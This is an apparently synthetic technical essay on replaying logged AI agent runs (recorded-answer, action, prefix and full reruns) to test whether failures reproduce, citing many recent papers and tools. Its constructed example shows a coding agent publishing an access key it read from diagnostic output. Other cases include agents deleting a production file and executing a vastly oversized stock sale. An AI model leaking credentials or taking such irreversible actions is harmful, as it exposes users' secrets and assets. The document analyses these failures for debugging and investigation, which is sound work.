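# Replaying recorded AI agent runs to check whether observed failures reproduce

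## What a recorded agent run contains and how it can be replayed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, so the model's text can run a command, change a file or send a message. A run normally leaves a log, and replay means executing all or part of that log again. Engineers mostly do this after a failure, such as an agent deleting a production file or publishing a password, to find out whether the failure recurs and at which step it began.

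"Replay" refers to several procedures that have little in common except that they start from a log. Some reproduce only what the log contains. Others rebuild the state of the environment the agent acted on, including its files and databases. Still others put a live model back into the recorded situation to see how it behaves. Evidence from one kind of replay does not carry over to the others. For example, playing back a log perfectly, however many times, does not show whether the model would do the same thing again.

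### The agent loop and its record

A run starts when the harness, the program around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the task, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns text and executes nothing itself. A tool call is a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. If the text contains one, the harness passes the request to the software that carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) identifies this closed loop between generation and execution as the feature that separates an agent from a chat interface. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

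Prompts carry forward the results of earlier steps, so an early mistake can affect many later ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and builds on the misunderstanding, unnoticed, until it falls into an infinite loop. The end of that run would show the loop but not its cause. The paper therefore emphasizes the trajectory, which is the ordered record of a run's prompts, model outputs, and tool calls with their arguments and results. It lists four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what the environment returned.

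*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for recovering long runs. The system writes one line of structured text to disk for every model call and tool call. The line for a model call contains the messages sent, the model's parameters, the tool descriptions and the provider's response. The line for a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error.

That is a detailed log by current standards, but it still omits most of what happens during a run. The environment state is everything outside the model that a tool call can read or change, including files, databases, clocks and random-number generators. The trajectory includes only the part of this state that comes back as a tool result. If an agent runs a project's tests, the log will contain the printed output but not the temporary files the tests wrote or the servers they contacted. *Chronicle* (Chawla and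 Koul, 2026) states this limit for its replay tool, which records a call's input and output but not the work inside it. Reusing the recorded output is therefore faithful only if that output depends on the recorded input alone, so the guarantee does not cover a call that reads a clock or a database.

A recorded run can also be incomplete because of when a failure occurs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that decides at step 17 to create a support ticket. The ticket service creates it, but the agent's process dies before saving the result. A transcript assembled after the restart may omit the call or show a request with no reply, even though the ticket exists. Shared logging formats help different programs read each other's logs, but Jarmak points out that two programs can both identify a model call in a log when neither can reconstruct how the call changed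 the state of the work.

Menzo and colleagues want researchers to keep much more than the trajectory. Their list includes software versions, human interventions, the files the run produced, the reason it stopped, and the configuration both as the user requested it and as the software resolved it. The resolved configuration matters for replay because a request for any recent version of a package does little to help someone rebuild the environment a month later.

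### Record and replay in ordinary software

Programmers faced this problem long before there were agents. The usual way to find a bug is to run the program repeatedly on the same input, narrowing down the location of the fault each time. Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux (2000), in *Execution replay and debugging*, call this cyclic debugging and note that it assumes the program does the same thing on every run. Programs made of several cooperating processes often behave differently between runs. A debugger also changes the timing of these processes, which may make the symptom disappear (programmers call such faults Heisenbugs).

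Their survey covers the standard remedy, execution replay. In the record phase, a tool logs whatever could differ between runs. In the replay phase, the program runs again and the tool feeds it the logged values. Keyboard, disk and network input and clock readings are fairly simple to handle this way. Interrupts take more work because the tool must also log when each one occurred and deliver it at the same point in the program's execution.

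The best-known modern tool of this type is rr, which Mozilla developers built to capture rare, intermittent test failures in Firefox (O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, *To Catch a Failure*). *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2016) explains its principle. Processors are mostly deterministic, so one can draw a boundary around some state and computation, record every input that crosses the boundary and every source of variation inside it, and then run the computation again with the recorded values. If the recording has missed nothing, the state inside the boundary will match the original.

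In rr, the boundary is between the program and the core of the operating system. When a program reads a file during recording, rr saves the data that the system returns. During replay, rr lets the program run up to the same request, skips the request, and writes the saved data into memory as though the system had returned it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that replay therefore performs no file operations and reproduces only the effects that the program could see. This matters a great deal for agents. If a recorded program deleted a file, it will behave during replay as if the file had gone, but the disk will stay as it was.

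The level at which to record is a matter of judgement. Ronsse and colleagues observe that a replay faithfully reproduces events above the level at which the tool records, but gives no information about those below it. Recording at a lower level captures more but takes more time and storage, and the extra work can disturb the run. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording thread scheduling and the messages between parts of a program, partly because rr's complete logs grow so large. An agent's trajectory is usually recorded at a still higher level, as whole model calls and whole tool calls. A single tool call may start a dozen programs whose activity is not recorded.

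The analogy with rr has an important limit. rr reruns the computation inside the recording boundary, which is what the programmer wants to examine. In an agent run, the model's answers are among the inputs that vary, because the same prompt can yield different text, so a recorder like rr stores them and plays them back. Only the harness runs again, and it is often not the part anyone suspected of causing the failure.

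### Four procedures

Agent developers replay different parts of a run for different purposes. The procedures below differ in which parts come from the record and which run live.

| Procedure | Model | Tools | Harness | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-answer replay | Does not run; its answers come from the record | Do not run; their results come from the record | Live | Given the same answers, does the harness do the same things? |
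| Action replay | Does not run | Live, in a fresh or restored environment | Only the part that executes tool calls | Do the recorded actions have the same effects again? |
| Prefix replay | From the record up to a chosen step, then live | From the record up to that step, then live | Live | From this point in the run, does the model go on to the same failure? |
| Full rerun | Live | Live | Live | Does this task, in this set-up, lead to the failure again? |

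Recorded-answer replay must match each request to its stored answer. Two designs do this without assuming that the model would give the same answer again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entire request, including the messages, model name and tool descriptions, and returns the stored response only if the hashes match. Chawla and Koul match by order instead, so the third call to a given tool receives the third recorded answer. If the harness calls that tool more or fewer times than before, the lookup fails and the replay stops with an error.

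Action replay leaves out the model and most of the harness. A small driver program executes the recorded tool calls in order, in an environment reset to its starting state. The tools actually run, so files change. Programs that read the clock or the network may still give different results.

*AgentRewind* describes one way to do a prefix replay. Up to the chosen step, the system returns the recorded model responses and tool results without contacting the provider or invoking the tools. It restores the agent's working files from a saved copy instead of rerunning the old commands. Then it sends the model the exact messages recorded at the chosen step and runs everything after that live. If there is no saved copy of the files, an investigator can try to rebuild them by action replay of the early steps.

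A full rerun, which uses nothing from the earlier run, is the easiest procedure to carry out, but its results are also the easiest to misinterpret. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric* that "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." Providers change their models and request routing without notice, and the websites and databases that the agent reads have also changed since the earlier run. A new experiment may still be the right choice if the question is how often a task fails.

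A replay can also mix live and recorded calls. Chawla and Koul's main operation, cut-point replay, runs any chosen subset of calls live and serves the rest from the record, so a developer can put a repaired tool into an old run and see whether it blocks the bad action. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the agent works against frozen tool responses. In a live rerun, a difference may come from the agent or from a tool that now answers differently. Freezing the responses rules out a change in the tool, but the agent may make a call that the original run never made and that therefore has no stored response. The experimenter needs a rule for that case before starting.

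### A constructed example

The following run is a constructed example, with no real incident behind it. A user asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail, repair the fault and write up the cause. The agent takes eight steps:

1. It lists the project's files.
2. It reads the README, the project's introductory notes.
3. It runs the tests, and some fail.
4. It runs `make diagnose`, a ready-made command that the README recommends.
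5. It edits a configuration file.
6. It runs the tests again, and they pass.
7. It writes a report.
8. It posts the report on a public page, with an access key in it.

The key came from the diagnostic command at step 4, which started a script that read the key from a credentials file and printed it deep inside a long output. The harness gave the model the whole output but saved only the command and the first few lines. It also logged each message once, rather than the full prompt at every step, so no complete copy of the output exists. A reader of the log sees a harmless-looking command at step 4 and the key in the report at step 7, but cannot see where the key came from.

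*Recorded-answer replay* would run the harness without executing any commands. If the replay tool matches answers by order, the harness would complete all eight steps. At step 7 the recorded model output would contain the report, including the key, and at step 8 the harness would receive the old confirmation that the post succeeded, without posting anything. The failure would appear to recur, but the investigator would learn nothing new about where the key came from. A tool that matches by hash would stop at step 5, where the harness would build its prompt from the shortened output. The prompt's fingerprint would differ from the original, so the lookup would fail. The mismatch would reveal that the log of step 4 is incomplete.

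*Action replay* would actually run `make diagnose`. If the restored environment had a dummy key in the credentials file and a monitor logged every file the script opened, the investigator could see the script read the key. The other three procedures cannot show this if their live part starts after step 4. In an action replay, the call at step 8 would publish the report a second time unless someone redirected it to a stand-in page. The report written at step 7 would contain the old key regardless of what the script printed, because its text comes from the record. The old key's presence there is therefore not evidence that step 4 supplied it. The dummy key would appear in the new output of step 4 but not in the report, showing that no model used that output to write the report during the replay.

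The result of a *prefix replay* can depend on how many recorded steps are kept. Suppose the investigator keeps steps 1 to 4 and lets the model continue from step 5. The rebuilt prompt has only the first lines of the diagnostic output, which don't include the key, so the continuation would probably end without a leak regardless of how the model handles keys. Keeping only steps 1 to 3 avoids this problem, but the live model may then choose a different command at step 4. The investigator could also rerun the diagnostic script in the restored environment and put its full output, including the dummy key, into the prompt for step 5. This tests how the model handles a key in its prompt, provided the new output resembles the lost one.

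A *full rerun* would give a live model the original task and a clean copy of the project. The model might skip the README, fix the configuration file immediately and never run the script, or run the script but leave the key out of its report. A second leak would show that the task can produce this failure again, though possibly by another route. A run without a leak would not disprove the original one, and a single such run gives little evidence of how often leaks occur. The rerun would also be affected by anything that has changed since the original run. If a colleague has stopped the script from printing credentials, the agent would be working on a different project from the one in which the key leaked.

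## What has to match before a failure counts as reproduced

Suppose a second run of the coding agent also publishes an access key. It may have leaked a different key, or the same key by another route. Whether the failure recurred depends on what the investigator compares. Replay fidelity measures how closely a replay matches the original run on a specified feature, so the same replay can score perfectly on one feature and badly on another.

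### What an investigator can compare

The weakest comparison in common use is between verdicts, the pass or fail results from the task's automatic checker, because very different runs can fail the same check. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) compared restored runs with live ones and got the same final verdict in all 24 states they tested, even where the runs had diverged.

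A stricter comparison requires the same type of failure at the same location. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. The model finds the failure in the new trajectory, assigns it to one of four categories (such as stalled progress or a breach of the task's constraints), and compares its location and category with labels from human annotators. In one case, the original agent received a normal reply from Wikipedia's API, but the replay received an error for sending too many requests. The paper does not count such a run as a reproduction, even if both failures belong to the same category.

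The location of a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since the three annotators all chose the same step in only 74% of 536 failures. A check of 72 of the judge's decisions found five confirmed errors, all missed reproductions.

Comparing the final state means comparing the files and databases that each run left behind. The investigator has to decide which parts to compare and in what form. Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* that two logs of database changes can differ even when the final rows agree, for example because the same updates ran in a different order. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare state after every step of a coding run in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Their fingerprint of the state covers the changed files, except caches and logs, as well as the version-control status and the return code, a number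 that indicates whether a command succeeded.

Shen and colleagues also compare the text that the tools returned. An exact comparison would fail on trivial differences such as timestamps, so they mask such values with 26 rules. They fixed the rules before the first agent run so that they could not later mask an inconvenient difference. Masking is still risky if a live model will continue from the replay, because the model may react to text that the comparison ignored.

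Some studies compare much less. *The Replay Gap* (2026) compares only return codes and reports one mismatch in 11,702 replayed actions. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 trajectories under their stricter test. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison method may not explain all of the difference. But a command that prints the wrong key normally returns the same code as one that prints the right key, so near-perfect agreement on return codes is weak evidence that the replay reproduced what the agent read.

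One can also compare the exact requests the harness sends. Luan and colleagues' replay tool checks the position and content of every model and tool request in the recorded part of a run and stops at the first mismatch.

Hidden process state is the hardest thing to compare. It includes open connections, values in a program's memory and random-stream positions, which may not appear in any file or printed output. Liu and Lu found two replays with the same outputs, database rows and verdict but different random-stream positions. When given the same request afterward, the two replays wrote different rows.

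These comparisons run roughly from weak to strong, but runs that match on a stronger one do not always match on the weaker ones. *Replayable Financial Agents* states that agreement on a detailed object implies agreement on a coarser one only if the coarser one can be computed from it. For example, two runs with the same ordered list of tool names must have used the same set of tools. But neither the list of tool names nor the final decision can be computed from the other, so runs can match on one and differ on the other. On synthetic data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision across three trials in 84% of cases and its sequence of tool names in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a faulty trade record, but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. Another model repeated its tool sequence on three compliance cases but changed its decision.

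The coding agent's leak can illustrate both kinds of mismatch. Suppose the checker fails any run that puts an access key on the public page, and the project contains an old build log with the same key. Suppose also that the diagnostic script prints the key for one of two accounts, chosen at random by a long-running test server.

In a full rerun, the model skips the diagnostic command, reads the build log, makes the same configuration change and publishes the key. In an action replay that posts to a stand-in page, the server's random-number generator is at a different position, so step 4 prints the other account's key.

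| Object compared with the original | Full rerun | Action replay |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Matches | Matches |
| Failure type and location (a key in the report) | Matches | Matches |
| Final state of the project files, apart from the report | Matches | Matches |
| Printed outputs | Differ | Differ at step 4 |
| Tool requests | Differ | Match |
| Server's random-stream position | Unknown | Differs, judging by the key at step 4 |

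Some of the matches in the last column are not evidence, because the replay took the tool calls and the report's text from the record. A match is evidence only if the replay could have come out differently. The "unknown" in the table also needs to stay separate from "differs". Liu and Lu separate the two throughout their audit, because a state that nobody measured may have matched.

### The same symptom from another cause

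Debugging researchers met this problem when they tried to reduce the overhead of recording with replay systems that record less and guarantee less. *Debug Determinism* (Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues, 2011) compares these guarantees. Under value determinism, the replay reads and writes the same values in memory at the same points as the original. Output determinism guarantees only the same output. The lightest version records only the outputs and works out an execution that could have produced them. Failure determinism guarantees only the same final failure. The system records nothing during the run and afterwards searches for an execution that ends in the state described by a bug report or memory dump.

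Suppose a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5. An output-deterministic system may replay this as 1 plus 4, which also gives 5. The output matches, but the replay contains no error.

A replay can also reproduce a failure but with the wrong cause. Zamfir and colleagues describe a server that drops messages because two parts of the program interfere with each other in a shared buffer. A replay system that guarantees only to reproduce the symptom may produce a run in which network congestion caused the loss. The developer cannot fix congestion, so they stop looking and the fault stays in the program. Feng, Khorasani and colleagues give the same warning about systems that reproduce only an error state.

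Zamfir and colleagues propose debug determinism, which requires a replay to reproduce the same failure with the same root cause. They define the root cause as the absence of the condition on the program's state that a fix would enforce. For example, if a check on the length of an input would have prevented a crash, the root cause is the missing check.

"Debug Determinism: The Sweet Spot for Replay-Based Debugging" proposes a score called debugging fidelity. The score is 1 if a replay reproduces the failure with its original cause and 0 if the failure does not appear. If the failure appears with a different cause, the score is 1/n, where n is the number of possible causes. The paper's test case was Hypertable, a database that lost rows when several clients loaded data into one table at once. A timing fault had sent the rows to the wrong servers, but a server crash or a client running out of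 memory could have produced the same symptom. With three possible causes, a replay that guaranteed only the symptom scored 1/3. The score is only a rough guide because it gives every possible cause equal weight and requires a complete list of them, which an investigator seldom has before finding the cause.

Defining a root cause by the repair that would have prevented the failure is useful for agents, but it makes the cause depend on which repair the investigator considers. Stopping the diagnostic script from printing keys would have prevented the original leak but not the leak through the build log, so judged by that repair, the two leaks have different causes. Filtering keys out of every public post would have prevented both, so judged by that repair, they share a cause. An investigator who claims to have reproduced "the same failure" should therefore name the repair that would stop it.

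Repairs to the model itself fit the definition less well. For example, a new instruction not to publish keys may make leaks rarer without ruling them out, in which case no condition guarantees a correct run.

Luan and colleagues measure whether a failure recurs separately from whether the replay preserves the run's history (fidelity), because a failure can recur even when the history differs. When they compared the replayed history with the record, it matched in every attempt, but the failure did not always recur.

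### Three properties of a restored run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a transcript cannot establish that something in an agent's history, such as an earlier error, caused it to fail. A label on a finished run does not distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They propose restoring the run at a chosen step, changing only the history the model sees, and letting the run continue. This requires a good copy of the run, and they distinguish three properties a copy may have.

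The copy has to restore the executable state, which here means the environment state and the process state, including random-stream positions and open files or connections. The history shown to the model is kept separate so that an experimenter can change it while holding everything else fixed.

Exact replay is a stronger requirement. Two continuations, one from the original state and one from the copy, must be bit-for-bit identical when they use the same fixed rule for choosing actions and receive the same random values.

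The remaining property is that the original and the copy have the same distribution of outcomes. Here the continuations draw their random values independently, so any two may differ, but over many continuations each outcome must occur equally often from both.

Exact replay can fail even when the outcome distributions are equal. If the test server picks the first account in the original run and the second in the restored copy, exact replay has failed. Both servers may still pick each account half the time, and the leak rates would then be equal. But if two states give identical continuations for every possible set of random values, their outcome distributions must also be equal under that rule for choosing actions.

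Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, which reports the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. The required rate is set in advance, and a fixed rule, called a probe policy, chooses the actions in both the restored and reference runs. The reference must be the live run or one rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again. Comparing restored copies only with one another can miss a defect they share. In their snapshot experiment, the copies agreed with one another in every state, but many differed from the live run. Showing that two copies came from the same list of commands is also not enough, since the same commands can lead to different states. The certificate should also count restorations that failed to complete, because leaving them out would inflate the rate.

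### When the weaker property is enough

How closely a replay must match the original depends on the claim being checked. A claim about what happened in one particular run needs exact replay, while a claim about how often something happens needs only the same distribution of outcomes. For example, Shen and colleagues estimate an agent's chance of success from each step of a failed run by restoring the state at that step and continuing many times with new random seeds. Replaying the continuations exactly would produce the same ending every time, so it couldn't be used to estimate that chance.

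Some claims can be checked with an even looser match. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) studies how much work agents create for the servers that run language models. It compares the sequence of call types in each run with the recorded one, on a scale where 1 means identical. Live reruns scored only 0.68 to 0.70, while replays scored 0.92 to 0.94. But the reruns' median token loads were 1.01 to 1.16 times the recorded loads, about as close as the replays' 0.74 to 1.05 times. An engineer who wants to know the typical total load could therefore use a rerun whose calls come in a different order.

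Backup systems require an intermediate degree of matching. *HyCoR* (2021) describes a system in which a standby copy takes over when a server fails. The standby's replay must reproduce the server's externally visible behaviour. Its internal state may differ from the server's, but it must be one that could have produced the same behaviour, or the standby could not continue correctly. A prefix replay of an agent involves a similar handover from the recording to the live model.

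Investigating a single incident requires more than equal distributions. If a company needs to know whether the diagnostic script printed the key on a given day, learning that similar runs leak equally often does not help. Zamfir and colleagues left open which guarantee suits forensic work. Requiring every bit to match is probably too strict, since most of a computer's state doesn't affect whether a script opens a credentials file. But the investigator rarely knows beforehand which parts matter. In the example, the server's position in its random stream looks irrelevant until the wrong key appears.

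There are two arguments against always requiring a certificate. First, a certificate covers only the path that the probe policy took, and a live model may do something the probe never tried. Second, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran their snapshot experiment without a model, and they state that nobody has measured whether such restoration defects change a model's behaviour. Their experiment therefore shows that a plausible restoration can be wrong, but not that wrong restorations have misled a study of agents.

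Another difficulty is that the weaker property, equality of distributions, takes many runs to support, whereas a single mismatch refutes exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sketch a design, not yet run, in which 288 paired states with three repetitions per condition could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. Showing that two success rates are within five points of each other would take roughly 1,500 effective pairs, unless a pilot study showed that the paired results varied less than Pakhomov and Nijkamp assumed. For a study of one incident, checking the relevant state against the record is usually a better use of effort.

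### How many replays

After deciding what counts as a reproduction, the investigator estimates how often it happens. Let p be the chance that one replay reproduces the failure. If n replays are independent, the chance that all of them reproduce it is p^n, which is small when p is low. If all n do reproduce it, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that gives this result a 5% probability. Solving p^n = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n). If none of the replays reproduces the failure, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

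| Independent replays | Lower bound if all reproduce the failure | Upper bound if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Three reproductions in three reruns are compatible with a failure that occurs in well under half of all runs, and one clean rerun rules out almost no failure rates. The formula also assumes that the investigator chose n beforehand. The 37% figure does not apply if someone keeps rerunning until three reproductions come in a row and then reports only those three.

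Shen and colleagues treat a run as unrecoverable when this kind of upper bound on its chance of success falls below 15%. They use Edwin Wilson's approximate formula, which would require 16 continuations that all fail. The exact formula above would require 19. The continuations can count as separate draws because each starts from the restored state with a new seed.

A system also appears more consistent when each case is replayed fewer times. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of an agent that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three replays will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time.

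These bounds do not apply to repeats of a deterministic procedure, because p^n multiplies the chances of separate events that could each have gone differently. Twenty recorded-answer replays of one run will normally all give the same result, so the last 19 add no information about how often the model fails. Entering n = 20 in the formula would give a lower bound of 86% for a rate that the procedure never sampled. The same objection applies to live runs that share a fixed seed, if the seed determines everything that could vary. Such repeats do test whether the replay machinery is stable. Liu and Lu describe their own pairs of fixed-seed replays as a check on technical repeatability, not an estimate of a failure probability.

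Two runs can also differ without being independent samples. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes an episode that a network error cut short. The researchers reran it with the same model, prompts and seeds, but the new output differed from the part already completed, because matching seeds do not guarantee identical results on graphics processors. They replaced the lost episode with the new run and did not count it as additional independent evidence.

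Independent replays of one failure do not show how far the result applies to other failures. Replaying 20 different failures once each gives information about how often failures in that collection reproduce on average, but little about any one of them. The result supports a claim about a wider population only if the researcher sampled the failures from that population. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose their 24 states to cover combinations of settings, so they do not estimate a population rate from their result of no disagreements in 24. The usual two-sided formula would give an upper limit of 14% on the disagreement rate, but it assumes random sampling, which they did not use.

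## Tests of tools that replay recorded model and tool answers

Developers of tools that replay recorded answers tend to report that dozens or hundreds of replays all matched the original run. Much of that agreement is built in, because the tool reuses the recorded answers. How much more a perfect score shows depends on how the tool matches each new request to a recorded answer and on which faults would have caused a mismatch.

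### From recording to replay

A recorder, the program that stores the answers and later serves them, works in five steps:

1. During the original run, it intercepts the requests that the harness sends to the model and to tools.
2. It stores each request together with the response.
3. Later, a developer starts the harness again on the same task, with the recorder switched to replay.
4. For each new request, the recorder looks for a stored request with the same content, the same place in the sequence, or both.
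5. It returns the stored response, and the harness carries on as though the answer had just arrived.

Replaying the recorded answers should reproduce the run if the harness starts in the same state as before and its code is deterministic. The harness will send the same first request and get the same first answer, so it will compute the same second request, and so on to the end. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way of verifying agents' actions, proves a theorem of this form. The theorem assumes deterministic code and no hidden inputs, and it doesn't cover non-deterministic sources that the recorder failed to capture. The paper also describes replay fidelity as internal consistency, which doesn't imply that the outside world still resembles the world of the original run.

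A mismatch therefore means that one of the assumptions failed. Either the starting state was different, the harness has some randomness, or an input was not recorded. These faults are worth finding. A match is weaker evidence that the assumptions held, because an unrecorded input may have had the same value both times.

### Where to intercept the calls

One option is to intercept the agent's network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line program that places a proxy between the agent and the internet. The developer starts the agent through agrepl without changing its code, so the method works for agents in any programming language. The project's page describes the principle as "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution."

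A proxy records only network traffic. In the example of the coding agent that leaked a key, the agent lists files, runs tests and runs `make diagnose` on the local machine. A proxy would record the model's answers and the final post to the public page, but the local commands would run again during the replay, on whatever files were there at the time. If someone had repaired the configuration file by then, the tests at step 3 would pass, and the next prompt would not match the recorded one.

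Chronicle intercepts calls inside the program instead. A developer adds a one-line annotation to each function that calls the model, calls a tool or decides what the agent does next. Tisha, one of Chronicle's two developers, argues in the blog post *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* that network recorders break on streamed answers and when several calls share one connection. In a talk with the same title, Chawla and Koul (2026) add that about half of a typical agent, including its memory and local document search, never uses the network.

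Chawla and Koul's own approach, which records at the level of functions, also has gaps. A call that nobody annotated runs live during the replay, without any warning. The version of Chronicle they tested also does not capture tool calls that run in parallel.

### Matching requests to answers

The simplest rule is to return the recorded answers in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a testing method for business agents, shows how this fails. After a prompt change, an agent calls `get_policy` before `get_submission` instead of after it. The new order is harmless because neither read affects the other, but a replay by order gives each call the other's answer, so the test fails.

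Matching by content avoids that mix-up. The system in *The Log is the Agent* fingerprints the whole model request and, for a tool call, the tool's name and arguments. But repeated calls have the same fingerprint even when their results differ. The coding agent runs the same test command at steps 3 and 6, and the tests fail the first time and pass the second. A recorder that returns the first match would report failing tests at step 6, after the repair.

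Tisha's post prints a ten-line recorder with this weakness. It also looks for a stored answer before making any real call, so if a developer wrapped the test command with it during the original run, the agent would get the old failure at step 6 and the recorder would change the run it was supposed to record. The usual remedy is to count repeated requests, as in a testing package listed on pkgstats that returns the Nth recording for the Nth request with a given fingerprint. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* instead has the stand-in tools track a simulated state and matches on both arguments and state. In the example, the edit at step 5 would put the simulated project into a new state, in which the same command passes.

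Timestamps cause the opposite problem, where a match that should succeed fails. Many harnesses put the current time in the prompt, so the fingerprint changes on every run and no lookup succeeds. Random identifiers have the same effect. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) mentions that OpenAI generates random IDs for tool calls, and that the recorder in cagent, Docker's agent program, normalizes them before matching.

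Tisha recommends removing all such fields and sorting the rest into a fixed order before computing the fingerprint. Her code also rejects any object it does not recognize, because converting an unknown object to text can produce a memory address, which differs on every run and prevents a match without a visible error.

Removing a field assumes that it does not matter. A commenter on the post, using the name Muggle AI, pointed out that a later repair can make this assumption wrong. For example, if the publishing tool gains a rule against weekend posts, a recorder that ignores the time in the request will still answer a weekend request with the confirmation it stored on a Tuesday.

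The alternative is to record the clock as well. *agentrr*, a replay debugger for agents, stores clock readings and random draws along with the model and tool calls. *The Log is the Agent* requires the harness's code to take the time from the recorded event instead of from the computer. The replayed prompt then contains the original time, so it matches the recorded one without the time having to be removed, provided the developer has found every place where the code reads the clock.

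The following table applies four matching rules to these cases.

| Matching rule | Same command at steps 3 and 6 | Current time in the request | Two different tools called in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order among all calls | Correct answers | No effect | Wrong answers |
| Order among calls to the same tool | Correct answers | No effect | Correct answers |
| Content, first match | Wrong answer at step 6 | No match | Correct answers |
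| Content, counting repeats | Correct answers | No match | Correct answers |

The second rule, which Chronicle uses, matches by order and never checks the request, so it will serve an old answer to a question that has changed. The table, where this rule looks best, doesn't show that weakness. Chronicle guards against it by stopping when the number of calls to a function changes. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this check misses reorderings that leave the counts unchanged, and they suggest adding a fingerprint of the whole sequence, which would take little extra work. Luan and colleagues' tool avoids the weakness by requiring both position and content to match.

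VCR.py, an older web request recorder that many teams still use, matches requests even more loosely. By default, it compares their method and address and ignores the body, according to Tessl's *request matching* page. Requests to one model provider usually go to a single address with the prompt in the body, so requests with different prompts match under these settings.

### When no stored answer fits

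A recorder that finds no match can either stop or make a real call. ActiveGraph, a system described in *The Log is the Agent* for building agents around an event log, supports both behaviours. An ActiveGraph agent consists of small routines that react to new log entries and add their own. Some of these routines call a model.

ActiveGraph loads old runs in permissive mode by default. This mode copies the recorded events back and returns a stored response to any request whose fingerprint matches. If a developer has edited a prompt, the fingerprint no longer matches, so ActiveGraph sends the new prompt to the model and logs the new answer. The strict mode reruns every routine, compares each event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference with an error that names the event.

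A routine that reads the computer's clock passes a permissive replay, which does not check the routine's behaviour against the record, but fails a strict replay, which does. ActiveGraph forbids routines from reading the clock but cannot detect violations in advance, so it also uses strict replay to enforce the rule.

*The Log is the Agent* calls a clean strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which is slightly too strong even for the harness. A harness routine that inserts today's date will pass if the developer replays the run the same afternoon but fail the next morning. The paper does not claim that a clean replay proves the model's behavior is reproducible. It says that determinism is a property of replaying an existing log, not of running the agent.

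Permissive matching suits a developer who is revising prompts and wants fresh answers only where something changed. It is risky in an investigation because one unnoticed live call mixes new behaviour into the replay. If that call goes to a real tool, it may also delete another file or publish a second report. An investigator who wants to reproduce a recorded failure should use strict matching and block access to live services.

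### The perfect scores

Mudasiru tested agrepl in 250 replays across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0. This score is more informative because agrepl blocked all outgoing network traffic during the replays, so the agent could not have fetched an unrecorded answer. The median step took 98.3% less time, as expected when the agent no longer waits for a model.

The number 250 adds less evidence than it seems to, because Mudasiru proves that replay is deterministic under the paper's model of an agent. Repeated replays of one recording therefore mainly check that the software behaves as proved. For testing whether agrepl captures everything an agent needs, the effective sample is about five, the number of workloads. agrepl also classifies differences between HTTP headers as signal or noise, so a match in that comparison doesn't necessarily mean the bytes are identical. The project's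 roadmap includes approximate request matching, which would let more requests receive a recorded answer. A perfect score would then be weaker evidence, because some of the answers would belong to slightly different requests.

*The Log is the Agent* offers a demonstration instead of a benchmark. Its sample agent researches three companies for an investor and writes a memo on each. A run makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and records 671 events. Two runs produce byte-identical logs, but every answer comes from files that ship with the software, so no model is used even in the first run. The demonstration still shows that the surrounding code stays deterministic over a fairly long, branching run, which is hard to achieve when dozens of routines trigger one another.

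Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle by replaying a set of six recorded failures 20 times, with no differences and no model calls. The original runs had used a deterministic stand-in for the model, so rerunning them without replay would also have given the same results every time. Chawla and Koul say the test validates the replay mechanism and does not measure reproduction with a real provider.

None of these results is evidence about how a model behaves. Seyedkazemi Ardebili claims determinism only for the replay mode that substitutes stored answers.

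### Running repaired code against an old failure

Chawla and Koul's more interesting experiment uses cut-point replay, their method of putting repaired code into an old run.

Each of the six failures involves a small agent that makes a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In one, a user asks the agent to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the model puts 1,000 in the field for the number of shares, so the tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The other five are a refund whose amount came from the order's ID number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to far too many people, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. Chawla and Koul wrote a guard for each tool, such as a cap on the value of a trade.

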